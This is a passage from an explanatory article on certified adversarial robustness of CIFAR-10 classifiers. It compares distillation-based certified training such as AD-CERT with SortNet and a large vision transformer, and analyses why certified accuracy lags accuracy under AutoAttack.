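It is also unclear whether a network should imitate the teacher's hidden activations or its output. De Palma found that imitating activations gave a certified accuracy about one percentage point higher at 2/255 than imitating logits. But when Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with their own settings, its certified accuracy at that budget was 59.80 percent, compared with 65.20 percent for AD-CERT. CC-Dist had the higher AutoAttack accuracy in the same test, 69.97 percent compared with 68.38 percent, so its network may have been just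 as robust but harder to verify.

Certified accuracy remains far below the best accuracy under attack. At 8/255, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack, more than twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy and 35 points above SortNet's. Its accuracy should be at least as high at 2/255, where the allowed changes are smaller, so the gap there is at least about 10 points.

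Loose verification explains little of the gap at 8/255. The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 35.84 percent and an accuracy of 36.69 percent under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so a perfect verifier would raise its certified accuracy by less than one point. At 2/255, one could raise it by up to 3.3 points.

Making the network verifiable reduces accuracy more. At 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.3 points lower than its teacher's, and its clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower. Training on IBP intervals penalises the network for combinations of activations that no permitted input can produce, and reducing that penalty takes up capacity that the network could have used to separate the classes. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks also have a basic limitation at this budget, which would be consistent with SortNet's lead.

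Most of the gap at 8/255, about 33 points, is between AD-CERT's teacher and Wu and colleagues' transformer, neither of which has useful certificates. The teacher is a small convolutional network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, while the transformer has about 300 million parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic images. Certified training might also benefit from more data, and De Palma cites a study in which generated images improved SortNet. But larger networks are harder to certify, because IBP's overestimates can grow with depth and exact verification can take exponentially longer.
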